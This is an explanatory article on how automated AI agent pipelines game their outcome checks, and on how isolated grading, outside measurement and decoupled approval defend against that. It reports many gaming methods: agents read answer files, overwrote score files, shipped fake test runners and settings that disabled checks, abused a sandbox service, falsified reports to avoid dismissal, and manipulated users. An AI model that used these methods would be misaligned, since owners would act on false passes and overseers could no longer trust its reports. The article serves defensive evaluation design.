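# Placing outcome checks beyond the reach and foresight of automated AI pipelines

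## How a replanning pipeline comes to game its own check

A replanning pipeline is an automated system that works towards a goal in rounds. In each round it makes a plan, acts on it, and reads the result of its outcome check, a measurement of the finished work that decides whether the pipeline has succeeded. It plans again until the check passes or a budget runs out. Firms build these pipelines from AI agents, which are large language models with tools for running code and editing files. The verifier is the program, model or person that carries out the check and gives the verdict.

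A replanning pipeline sometimes gets a passing verdict without achieving what its owner asked for. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that "appear successful under the evaluation signal while violating the intended objective". The resulting verdict is a false pass, which can do more harm than a reported failure because the owner goes on to use the work.

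### The loop, and what it keeps

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents, to rewrite its old invoicing program in a modern language. The company supplies 400 tests, each of which feeds an archived order into the new program and compares the resulting invoice with the old program's invoice. The orchestrator is allowed to replan up to 20 times.

In each round, the orchestrator reads the request, along with any failures from the round before, and chooses a plan, such as rewriting the module that computes sales tax. Its worker agents write the code. The verifier runs the 400 tests and returns a list of those that failed. If the list is empty, the loop stops and the company starts billing customers with the new program. If 12 tests failed, the orchestrator gets those 12 in its next prompt and uses them to make a new plan.

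The company wants correct invoices for future orders, but the stopping rule covers only 400 comparisons with expected invoices. Both a plan that calculates the tax correctly and one that memorises the 400 expected invoices produce an empty list of failures, so the loop keeps whichever comes up first.

A little arithmetic shows where this bites hardest. Suppose that in each round the pipeline has a chance *h* of passing through good work and a chance *g* of passing through a flaw in the check, and that otherwise it fails and tries again. Among the runs that end in a pass, the share of false passes is then *g* / (*g* + *h*). With *h* at 10% and *g* at 1%, about one pass in eleven is false. Make the job harder, so that *h* drops to 1%, and half of them are false, although the pipeline is no more inclined to cheat than before. Where honest work cannot pass at all, every pass is a false one. (More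 rounds leave this share alone, though they do raise the odds that a run ends in a pass of either kind.)

Real rounds are not independent, because each failure steers the next plan, and this probably makes matters worse. In *CheatBench*, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to design a protein and told it that a manager would use the result to assess its abilities. After the checker rejected seven designs, the agent searched for a colleague's designs, wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and opened the file in its next step. The checker accepted only sequences that the researchers had planted, so *h* was zero and more honest rounds could not have helped.

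A false pass can occur without any intent to deceive, or even a shortcut. Suppose the new program rounds foreign-currency totals the wrong way and none of the 400 tests includes a foreign-currency order. The program passes, the loop stops, and customers abroad get wrong bills.

### Reach and foresight

How large *g* can get depends a good deal on the pipeline's environment. Reach is the pipeline's ability to change the verifier, its inputs or its recorded verdict other than by doing the task. Foresight is its ability to know or predict what the verifier will check, when it will check, and what answer will pass.

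```
Intended:   action → real outcome → measurement → verdict
Reach:      action → measurement
Foresight:  knowledge of the check → choice of action
```

On the intended path, the verdict is informative because the pipeline can change it only by changing the invoices the program produces. Reach gives the pipeline another way to change the verdict. If a worker agent can write to the folder of expected invoices, it can alter the expected totals to match whatever the new program prints, and the tests pass with the tax still wrong. Foresight leaves the measurement accurate but distorts the agent's choice of action. An agent that has read the 400 orders can write a program that handles only those orders. The verdict is then correct for those 400 invoices but almost useless for predicting whether the program will handle another order correctly.

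Evaluators have seen both foresight and attempts at reach. In a case of foresight, NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a security challenge by finding a published write-up online and submitting the answer from it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an attempt at reach during a test that it had mistakenly made impossible to solve. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that one model kept trying and used an outside service to try to get at AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

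Access to a single folder can give an agent both reach, by letting it overwrite the expected invoices, and foresight, by letting it read them. Making the folder read-only prevents only the overwriting. The rounding error passed the tests without reach or foresight, because no test happened to contain a foreign order. But an agent with foresight can see that gap and plan to exploit it.

### Four yardsticks for gaming

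Judging a check requires knowing what share of its passes are false. Nobody can see this directly in ordinary use, and a company that could would use that knowledge as its check. Asking the model gives only weak evidence. Help Net Security reports that AISI's models named their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Researchers therefore set up situations in which they can detect gaming, and most of the evidence on how to design checks comes from four of these.

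One way to detect gaming is to make the task impossible and count the passes. If the company changed an expected invoice to require a tax rate that its own instructions forbid, any program that followed the instructions would fail that test, so a pass would reveal the gaming. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with inconsistent tests, uses this method. But as Phan and colleagues point out, an agent may reasonably assume that a contradictory test is broken and repair it openly. A count of passes alone does not distinguish this from cheating.

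Phan and colleagues also measured how much an impossible goal can inflate the rate. They used a chess evaluation by Dean Valentine, whose prompt asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do by its own play. The agents had access to a chess engine, and the evaluation counted any use of it during the game as cheating, though the prompt did not make clear whether such help was allowed. When Phan and colleagues reran the evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of 20 games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. They then changed one sentence so that the prompt asked about chess ability against "other players", and the rates fell to 15% and zero. Passes on impossible tasks therefore show what a pipeline does when *h* is zero and it may well suspect that. The rate of such passes is likely to overestimate how often the pipeline would cheat on jobs it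 could do honestly.

The gap between visible and held-out scores is weaker evidence of gaming. The pipeline can read or run visible tests while it works; held-out tests cover the same task, but it never sees them. Suppose the company kept back 100 of its 400 tests, and the new program passed 98% of the visible ones and 80% of the rest. Some of that 18-point gap comes from fitting to the visible tests, but ordinary overfitting also opens a gap, without any shortcut. A copied solution passes both sets and leaves no gap. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy and compared three detectors: held-out tests, a language model judge, and an alarm for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added very little.

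Researchers can also close a leak and see how far the score falls. NIST recounts that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15%. That drop can understate how often the models looked up answers, because they could have solved some of those questions unaided, or overstate it if they also used the site for legitimate help. It also doesn't include the effect of leaks that remain open.

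A related method is to leave the leak open, read the transcripts and remove the passes obtained by cheating. When Kouremetis (2026) did this in *Every Model Cheats* for 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%. The way cheated runs are counted can greatly change the result. METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, normally counts runs that break the rules as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, on that basis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an even chance of finishing tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raised that figure to over 270 hours.

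The last of the four measures is the attack success rate, which is how often deliberate attempts to pass the check without doing the task succeed. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to audit benchmarks for weaknesses, drawing on eight kinds of flaw that recur in past incidents. The attack success rate measures what the check allows, but not how often a pipeline doing ordinary work would look for the flaw, and a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. It is arguably still the most useful of the four for a designer, because it tests the check rather than the habits of whichever model the company runs this year.

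### How often current models game checks

Two recent measurements ask how often agents take an opportunity to cheat when one is lying about, and they disagree by a wide margin.

Most CheatBench environments combine an assignment that implies honest work, a planted clue, and a defined act that counts as cheating, usually opening a file that holds answers. Failed attempts generally count too. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten equally weighted categories and found overall cheating rates from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. These figures date quickly, and Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) gives the first results, for an earlier set of models, as 48.2% to 81.5%.

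The overall rate also averages over large differences between tasks and between models. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games but in all the knowledge-work tasks, in which the model produces documents for a client. In software engineering, the category closest to the invoicing job, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models never looked for the existing fix, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 68% of tasks.

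The other measurement is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company. For each of 20 models, it lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete "ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the tracker's launch in December 2026, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Three models have published rates in both measurements and can be compared directly.

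| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Sampling error accounts for some of this; the interval around the tracker's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But CheatBench is higher on all three, which may be because honest work cannot succeed in several of its environments. The drawing contest keeps every valid entry in sixth place, the jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces, and the writing check gives its top mark only to a near-copy of a rival's text. The agents are not told this, so they keep failing while a clue is visible to them, which is again the case where *h* is zero. If Gray Swan's tasks are as ordinary as its description implies, agents can usually pass them honestly.

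The two also count different acts. CheatBench mostly measures illicit foresight, since its typical offence is reading an answer. The tracker's definition, as Faisal gives it, includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, which involved no answer key, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

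It is less clear why models differ so much. AISI ran five models 475 times each and caught all five cheating, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of cases according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate did not rise with capability, and AISI attributed the differences mainly to training. NIST, by contrast, reports that more capable models generally cheated more on the impossible benchmarks, and in CheatBench the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than current models on matched tasks. Those older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of the ones they found. Plausibly, finding a shortcut takes ability, while using it depends on training. The low cheating rate of Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, fits this explanation.

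These rates depend on the prompt and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) as well as on the model. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own harness to a general-purpose one, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate only fell from 74.9% to 58.9%.

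The invoicing company should add such a sentence, which is easy to do, and consider these figures when picking its model, but it should not expect the problem to go away. Kouremetis's sternest prompt listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure, yet eight of the 22 models still produced cheated passes under it, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, that is, from foresight towards reach. Whatever model it runs, the company can use file permissions to stop the worker agents from writing to the folder of expected invoices.

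## Grading in an environment the pipeline cannot write to

A read-only folder protects the expected invoices, but the verdict also depends on the test runner, its settings, the libraries it loads and the file that holds the score. On a shared machine, a worker agent may be able to change any of these. A separate grading environment protects most of them at once. It is a fresh machine or container (a sealed-off software environment with its own files) that the pipeline cannot enter. It receives only the declared outputs, which are the files the company has named in advance as the finished work.

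Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's switch to this arrangement. In the practice tasks it generated to train its Beam model, the agent and the verifier at first shared a runtime. The company separated them because the shared setup was "generally not robust to reward hacking". The report gives no reward hacking rates from before and after the switch, so this is an experienced developer's judgment, not a measurement.

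### The procedure

For the invoicing program, a grading run would go like this:

1. List everything that the verdict depends on.
2. Declare which files count as the submission.
3. Stop every process that the pipeline has left running.
4. Copy only the declared files to a fresh environment.
5. Rebuild the program there from its source.
6. Run it under an account that can neither read the expected invoices nor write the score.
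7. Record a pass only if all 400 tests ran and passed.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses most of these steps and resembles the invoicing job. An agent carries one codebase through 5 to 15 requests, and after each request a verifier in a separate container grades a copy of the workspace. The researchers also attacked their own verifiers, and the flaws they found and fixed show what several of the steps are for.

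The inventory should run from the archived orders to whatever determines when the loop stops. For the company, it includes the orders and expected invoices, the comparison script, the test runner and its settings, the compiler, the shared libraries, the tax tables, the system clock (invoices carry dates) and the score file. It also includes the orchestrator, if it reads and reports the score. If an agent can misreport a failure, the grading is still within the pipeline's reach, however well the company has isolated the tests. An ordinary program outside the pipeline should therefore read the score and stop the loop.

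The company could declare two outputs: the new program's source files and the list of libraries it needs. Compiled files, caches, test settings and the agents' own copies of the tests would be left out. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) used a similar rule, with a grader that read submissions from a single output folder. Zeng and colleagues copy more of the workspace, though a task can exclude build products, and their verifiers then scan it for forbidden programs. Declaring only a few outputs leaves less to inspect, but correct work will fail if the program needs a file that nobody declared, such as a table of currency codes.

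Leftover processes can act after the agent has finished. In *Multi-step SWE*, one attack on an early version of a verifier used a background process to overwrite the score with a pass. Zeng and colleagues now end the agent's processes before they compute the score, and they send the score through a channel that the agent cannot write to. The company should stop leftover processes before it copies the files, so that nothing changes them during the copy, and again before it records the score, because the submitted program can start new processes while the tests run.

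Rebuilding from source means the tests run on the code the company will keep, rather than on a compiled file of unknown origin. The rebuild should use the company's own compiler and test runner. In another early verifier, a submission passed by supplying its own version of a test-running component, which reported success for every test. The researchers fixed this by making the verifier load its own test runner first. The company also needs a new environment for each of the 20 rounds, since anything left over from grading round 3 could affect the verdict in round 4.

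The agents' code still runs in the grading environment even when the agents have no access to it, because the verifier has to run the new program to test it. Running that code as an unprivileged user, an account with few rights on the machine, limits what it can do. Before Zeng and colleagues added this protection to a task on tools for the programming language Go, a submission that read the expected outputs passed 62 of 133 cases. In the invoicing job, the verifier would give the program one order, collect the invoice it prints, and make the comparison in a separate process under a different account.

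A pipeline can still replan when its grader runs in a separate environment. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a research agent repeatedly improves another agent system and requests validation through a controlled interface. A grading service in a different container evaluates the candidate system and returns a score and records of the run, which the agent can use to plan its next change. The invoicing orchestrator could get its list of failed tests in the same way.

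Not every published design separates the two. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, set agents 60 software engineering tasks and grade the results in the agent's own container. Their grader is a language model that reads the agent's transcript, inspects and runs its code, and in some tasks can open the application in a browser. They add safeguards to compensate for the shared container:

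- The scoring criteria enter the container only after the agent has finished.
- The verifier stops leftover processes before grading and at two later points.
- It takes the grade from the grader's direct output, not from a file that the agent could change.
- It compares the grader program's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with that of the official release.
- It records signs of tampering, such as a score file that already existed.

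Most of these safeguards close a particular route, so the list can miss routes its compilers did not foresee. Heiner and colleagues do not measure how much the list reduces gaming. A company that can grade its invoicing program on another machine has little reason to take on this extra work, though some of the safeguards, such as delivering the criteria late, are still worth having.

### Checks that pass on error

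The invoicing loop, as first described, stops when the list of failed tests is empty. That list is also empty if the program doesn't compile, if the test runner crashes before the first test, or if a time limit ends the run before any comparison. Engineers call this failing open. An agent can easily exploit it to get a false pass, but a false pass can also happen by accident.

The company should count passes instead of failures, requiring 400 recorded passes and treating any missing, crashed or timed-out test as a failure. Zeng and colleagues give a score of zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit. Reflection AI does much the same for competitive programming tasks. It gives a submission credit only if every test passes, and none if the submission fails to compile, crashes or times out.

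This strictness also causes some correct programs to be rejected. Reflection AI found that time limits set for a fast language such as C++ could make a task impossible in Python, which is slower. It wrote reference solutions in Python and stopped offering a task in that language when the solution's running time was outside the normal range. The invoicing company can use its old program as the reference, because that program produced the expected invoices. If the old program does not pass all 400 tests under the new verifier, the verifier needs repair. The old program's running time also gives a starting point for the time limits.

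Some errors have nothing to do with the submission, such as the grading machine losing its connection. Heiner and colleagues discard attempts that end in an infrastructure error and run them again. In a replanning pipeline, it is safer to rerun the verifier on the same frozen files and record no verdict until a run finishes. If the company let the agents work again after each error, an agent that could trigger such errors could get extra attempts that did not count towards its 20 rounds.

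### What isolation would have prevented

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) worked out what several of these protections would have achieved in past cases of gaming. BenchShield is a system that monitors AI benchmarks and checks whether a score was achieved by the intended route. It divides that question into seven dimensions, each of which can fail on its own.

| Dimension | What it requires | A failure in the invoicing job |
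|---|---|---|
| Observation | Agents cannot see protected material | A worker reads the expected invoices |
| Authority | Agents cannot control anything that belongs to the verifier | A worker edits the comparison script |
| Handoff | Only declared outputs enter grading | An undeclared file travels with the source code |
| Score provenance | The score comes from the verifier | The loop reads a score file that a worker wrote |
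| Failure handling | Errors count as failures | A crash produces an empty list of failures |
| Release and reset | Logs and feedback reveal nothing protected, and no leftovers affect later runs | Files from grading round 3 remain in round 4 |
| Semantic adequacy | A pass means what the owner intended | No test includes a foreign-currency order |

Zheng and colleagues narrowed more than 31,000 public agent runs from three benchmarks to 456 with complete records. Three annotators reviewed each of these. They found gaming in 314 runs (69%), in 419 separate episodes across 178 task packages (a package is a task together with its files, settings and tests). The 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the collection includes exploits that people deliberately elicited.

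For each episode, the researchers asked whether a given mechanism alone would have made the agent's route impossible. They counted a package as fixed on a dimension only if the mechanism would have blocked every recorded episode involving that dimension.

A separate grading environment was by far the most effective mechanism, fixing between 82% and 95% of the exposed packages on observation, authority, handoff and score provenance. It was also the only mechanism to remove routes on handoff, score provenance, or release and reset. Hiding the verifier's files until grading time achieved most of the gain on observation by itself, so most of the leaks were probably just files somebody had left in the agent's environment.

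Making the task files read-only fixed about a third of the packages on authority. This permission, which ImpossibleBench also tried, is easy to set and stops a worker from overwriting an expected invoice. But the worker can still change the libraries that the tests load, write through a running service that has more rights than the worker does, or put the change into the submission. The company also has to set the permission from outside the agents' environment, since an agent with administrator rights may be able to restore its own write access.

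Running the agent as an unprivileged user fixed about half of the packages on observation and authority. This restricts the agent while it works, while the procedure above also restricts its code during grading. Tighter limits on system calls and blocking network access each removed only 2%. Blocking the network had little effect because the corpus contains mostly local exploits, and leaks through the web can matter much more on other tasks.

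No mechanism affected failure handling or semantic adequacy. Both depend on how the verifier interprets a result, and isolation only changes who can reach the verifier. A perfectly isolated check would still miss the rounding error in foreign invoices if no test covered it.

Failure handling is easy to underrate because agents seldom start there. In 110 episodes, the agent's route began on one link and ended on another. Among the most common combinations, 21 episodes led from control over the verifier's property to a check that passed on error, and 13 led from a bad handoff to the same kind of check. Isolating the verifier would block the usual ways in, but if the invoicing company keeps the empty-list rule, any agent that finds another way in will still have an easy last step.

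These percentages describe routes that a mechanism would have closed by design. Nobody reran the agents with the mechanism in place, so a figure of 90% does not mean that gaming would fall by 90%. An agent that finds one route closed may do the honest work, or it may look for another route, and a pipeline with 20 rounds gives it plenty of time to do so. In Kouremetis's hacking exercises, for example, cheating shifted from web searches towards the test infrastructure. The figures also can't be added together, because read-only files and an unprivileged user account may block some of the same episodes.

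BenchShield can also help with the inventory. Before any agent runs, it reads a task package and traces how an agent's influence, or protected information, could reach the score. Across five pooled passes over each package, it recovered 77% to 100% of the complete exploit chains that the annotators had documented, depending on the benchmark, while BenchJack, the auditing system from Wang and colleagues, recovered 23% to 94%. The comparison may favor BenchShield, because Zheng and colleagues switched off BenchJack's exploit generation and translated its findings into their own categories.

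During a run, BenchShield relies on records from outside the agent's control, such as which files entered grading and where the score came from. In 144 test runs, it reached a verdict 87.5% of the time and was right in 96% of those cases. It cleared none of the 60 runs with a deliberate exploit, though it wrongly flagged the agent in three honest ones. On a separate sample of 40 runs, a language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. That is worse than guessing, and much worse than the judge in *EvilGenie* did on unambiguous cases. The invoicing company should at least keep its own log of what entered each grading run, because the workers' transcripts may not be enough to settle a later dispute.

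Another reason to keep such records is that exploits often come late in a run. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through and the median first success at 76%, after the agents had done legitimate work. Inspecting the workspace at the start might have revealed the opportunity for an exploit, but it would have missed the exploit itself.

### Gaming rates before and after hardening

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark measures the rate of gaming before and after a change to the environment, which the BenchShield comparison does not. It gives agents multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or building a data pipeline, that can be solved honestly or through a shortcut. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Hardening the environment lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points without reducing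 task success. This was a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

In one episode, OpenAI's o3 had to find matching records in a large log, but it found a file in the task folder containing the answers meant for the grader and copied them. When Thaman removed that material from the agent's environment, the same agent searched the log itself. This took about eight tool calls, so removing the shortcut added little work.

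The grader ran outside the agent's environment throughout and recomputed the expected results on hidden data. The drop therefore measures the added effect of tighter access when grading is already separate, not the effect of separate grading. The benchmark also counts a forbidden act as an exploit whether or not the final answer is correct, so its exploit rate differs from the share of false passes.

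The benefit may be smaller in the invoicing job. Each agent tested had one attempt of at most 15 minutes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and each had only 40 runs on the main set of tasks. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on variants that were harder to solve honestly.

The arithmetic from the first section shows roughly how much the difficulty matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the exploit rates before and after hardening were the chance *g* that a round passes through a flaw in the check. If honest work passes in 10% of rounds, hardening cuts the share of passes that are false from 39% to 7%. If honest work passes in 1% of rounds, the share falls from 87% to 44%.

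### Submissions that carry settings or code the verifier relies on

A separate environment controls which files can enter grading, but the files it lets in can still be harmful. Agents have used permitted files to change the check from within the grading environment.

Zheng and colleagues describe one such case in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The verifier ran in its own environment and rebuilt the project from scratch, as the procedure recommends. But the submitted source files included a setting that switched off part of the proof checker, and the verifier applied it, so an invalid proof got full marks. Restricting access to folders would not have prevented this, because the setting was in files the agent was supposed to submit.

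Submitted code can have the same effect when the verifier runs it. In one task, the agent had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated two-legged robot. During grading, the program altered the robot's physical model so that almost any movement would pass the check. The agent never edited the model while it worked, so a log of its actions contained no forbidden write. In another task, the agent's program was meant to decide whether two mathematical answers were equivalent, but it found the verdict the verifier expected and returned that.

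Verifiers that open a submitted file in a way that lets it run code may not be rare. The annotators could not assign 43% of the enabling conditions in their corpus to a defined class, and about a fifth of the notes on those cases described such a verifier. Rebuilding in a fresh container does not prevent this, because the file's code runs after the rebuild.

The invoicing company would have this problem if the settings for the comparison were in the new program's source folder. A worker might raise the permitted difference between two totals from one cent to ten dollars, perhaps to get past a rounding problem it meant to fix later. The grading environment would then receive this setting with the source code, and 400 tests would pass there.

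The verifier should take every setting from the company's own copy and reject any that arrive with the submission. It should collect the invoices as plain text and never load the submitted program into its own process, where the expected invoices may be in memory. The program can work on disposable copies of the orders and tax tables, so if it changes a tax rate, the comparison still uses the original rate.

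Where possible, the check should also observe the program's behaviour instead of reading a setting that describes it. Zeng and colleagues learned this from a task in which agents had to update an old web application and remove its outdated functions. A submission could pass an early version of the check by turning off the warnings those functions produced. The verifier now captures the warnings inside the running application, where the settings cannot turn them off.

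The software that runs the containers also needs checking. In an episode that Zheng and colleagues examined, an agent was working under a restricted account that could not write to the protected output folder. It discovered that the sandbox's control service accepted commands from inside the container without checking who had sent them, and it used the service to put its answer in the folder. The verifier rejected the answer and the run scored zero, but the boundary had failed. No file in the task mentioned the control service, so even a careful reviewer of the task would have missed it. Before the invoicing company relies on its own grading environment, an engineer should log in with a worker agent's rights and check which services accept commands from that account.

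## Judging outcomes that the pipeline itself can change

A grading machine can hold a copy of the invoicing program, but not of the customers. Once the new program starts sending bills, some customers will write in about them. Suppose the company gives these support tickets to a second pipeline and checks two numbers each week: the share of tickets closed within two days and the average customer rating. If either number misses its target, the pipeline makes a new plan for the following week, up to 20 times.

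The pipeline can reach both targets by correcting bills and explaining them clearly. It can also close tickets without resolving them, invite ratings only from customers who sound pleased, or give a $20 credit to anyone who complains. The company can't just block the pipeline's access to customers and tickets, because the pipeline's job is to answer customers and update tickets.

### Changing the outcome or changing its measurement

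In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended way of raising that reward, which is to change the world, from tampering, in which the agent uses its reach to alter the reward formula or the information that goes into it. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and then stops driving. Closing an unresolved ticket corrupts the company's count in the same way.

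The $20 credit, by contrast, really does make the customer happier, and the rating records that accurately, so by these definitions the pipeline has not tampered with anything. The company has picked a measure that rewards giving its money away. It has to cap the credits or subtract them from the score, because protecting the measurement would not help.

Everitt and colleagues look for tampering incentives by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent can gain by influencing something only if arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to the reward. In the ticket pipeline, one path to the rating runs through the customer's problem and another through the choice of whom to survey. Isolation is meant to cut the second path. They doubt that this will hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering even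 when it can.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a service desk much like this one. Five agents in different roles handled successive contacts from one customer. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a shared cap applied to the total. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and all ten models did so at least once. Under stronger performance pressure, they paid more and checked the payment history less often. An automated repair of the workflow's controls then kept the total under the cap in all 20 new runs. However, those runs used only one model, and an auditing agent still flagged other possible problems in nine of them.

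Raters are also open to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from simulated users. In one task, where a booking tool failed and the user could not see this, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users were easy to sway, it learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. Extra safety training and filtering by a language-model judge helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

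Those models changed through training, whereas a replanning pipeline usually keeps the same model and changes its plans. But it selects plans by the same kind of metric, so it could keep using a plan that works on a few easily swayed customers from week to week.

Performance targets can also lead untrained agents to violate constraints. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8% across 12 models, with most at 25% or above. Direct tampering with a reward function appears much rarer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of cases in new environments, and further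 training did not eliminate the behaviour. The review cautions that such training conditions may not arise naturally.

### Outside measurement, delays and comparison groups

The company's simplest protection is to get its numbers from someone the pipeline cannot contact. A survey firm could take the customer list from the billing system, choose which customers to call, and report the results to management. The bank's records would show how much the pipeline paid out in credits. The pipeline then couldn't pick the respondents or edit the totals.

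*Survive at All Costs* (2026) illustrates the danger of letting an agent report its own results. In its experiment, language models had to calculate a company's profit and report it to the board, after a warning that continued losses would lead to dismissal. All four models reported accurately for 2020 and 2021, but three falsified 40% to 60% of their reports for 2022. These rates are rough, since the round percentages probably come from very few runs.

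An outside survey costs money, takes time and misses customers who don't answer. The pipeline also stays in contact with the people surveyed, so the survey firm may accurately record opinions that the pipeline has manipulated. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate if it needs them for its own work. It has no such reason to keep a survey's separate data accurate, so the company must make sure that the pipeline has no route to the survey firm's data.

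A customer who rates a conversation as it ends is partly predicting that the next bill will be right, and the pipeline can influence that prediction by sounding confident. The company can guard against this by waiting 30 days, so that the customer has time to see the bill, and counting the ticket as solved only if the customer has not reopened it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how delaying feedback affects chatbots that advise simulated shoppers. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored zero, and a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on its price. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. When the simulated shoppers saw the outcome of their purchase before giving feedback, both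 satisfaction and the score rose. A study with human participants also favoured the later feedback. The experiment supports judging outcomes after the fact, but it did not test a real 30-day wait, because another language model simulated the outcomes used in training.

A loop that actually waits 30 days in each round takes 600 days to complete twenty rounds. The company could let the pipeline use the weekly numbers to adjust its work, but use only the delayed number to decide whether it passes. The wait also gives the pipeline another month to discourage complaints or file them as new tickets, so the count should include every later contact about the same bill, however the ticket system labels it.

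Even with outside measurement and a delay, the company needs a comparison group, such as a random 10% of customers whom human staff handle from the start, to estimate how many tickets would have stayed closed anyway. If a clearer bill layout cuts complaints in both groups, the pipeline gets no credit for it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes something similar for a system that recommends research projects, which is to fund its choice along with a random project from the same list and reward the system for the difference in results.

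The comparison does not separate honest help from manipulation, because if the pipeline wins high ratings by giving out credits, its group will still beat the comparison group by a wide margin. The company should therefore apply the outside, delayed measure to both groups.

Small comparison groups also give imprecise estimates. Suppose 1,000 customers contact support in a month and about 20% reopen their tickets. If 100 of those customers are in the comparison group, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. An even split reduces this to about 5 points, but then staff must handle half the work that the company wanted to automate.

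### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, worked out a way for an agent to learn from feedback that it can corrupt. The feedback is approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is once its later consequences are taken into account. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and carries it out.
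2. It draws another action, the query, independently from the same policy.
3. The supervisor scores the query.
4. The agent reads the score, which the action it carried out may have corrupted.
5. The agent makes the query more or less likely in future, according to the score.

An ordinary learner receives the score for the action it has carried out. Suppose an honest plan deserves 5 points and a tampering plan deserves 1, but carrying out the tampering plan adds 10 points to the next score. The ordinary learner then receives 11 points for tampering and 5 for honesty. Under decoupled approval, if the agent carries out the tampering plan half the time, the score for either plan rises by 5 points on average. The honest plan then averages 10 and the tampering plan 6, which preserves the true difference of 4.

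The general argument takes one line. Let δ be the true approval of query *k* in situation *s*, *c* the corruption, and π the policy. The average push on the policy is

```
E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)]
```

The split is valid because *c* depends on the action carried out, which the agent drew independently of *k*. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so the agent can raise some only by lowering others. The corruption therefore has no effect on average.

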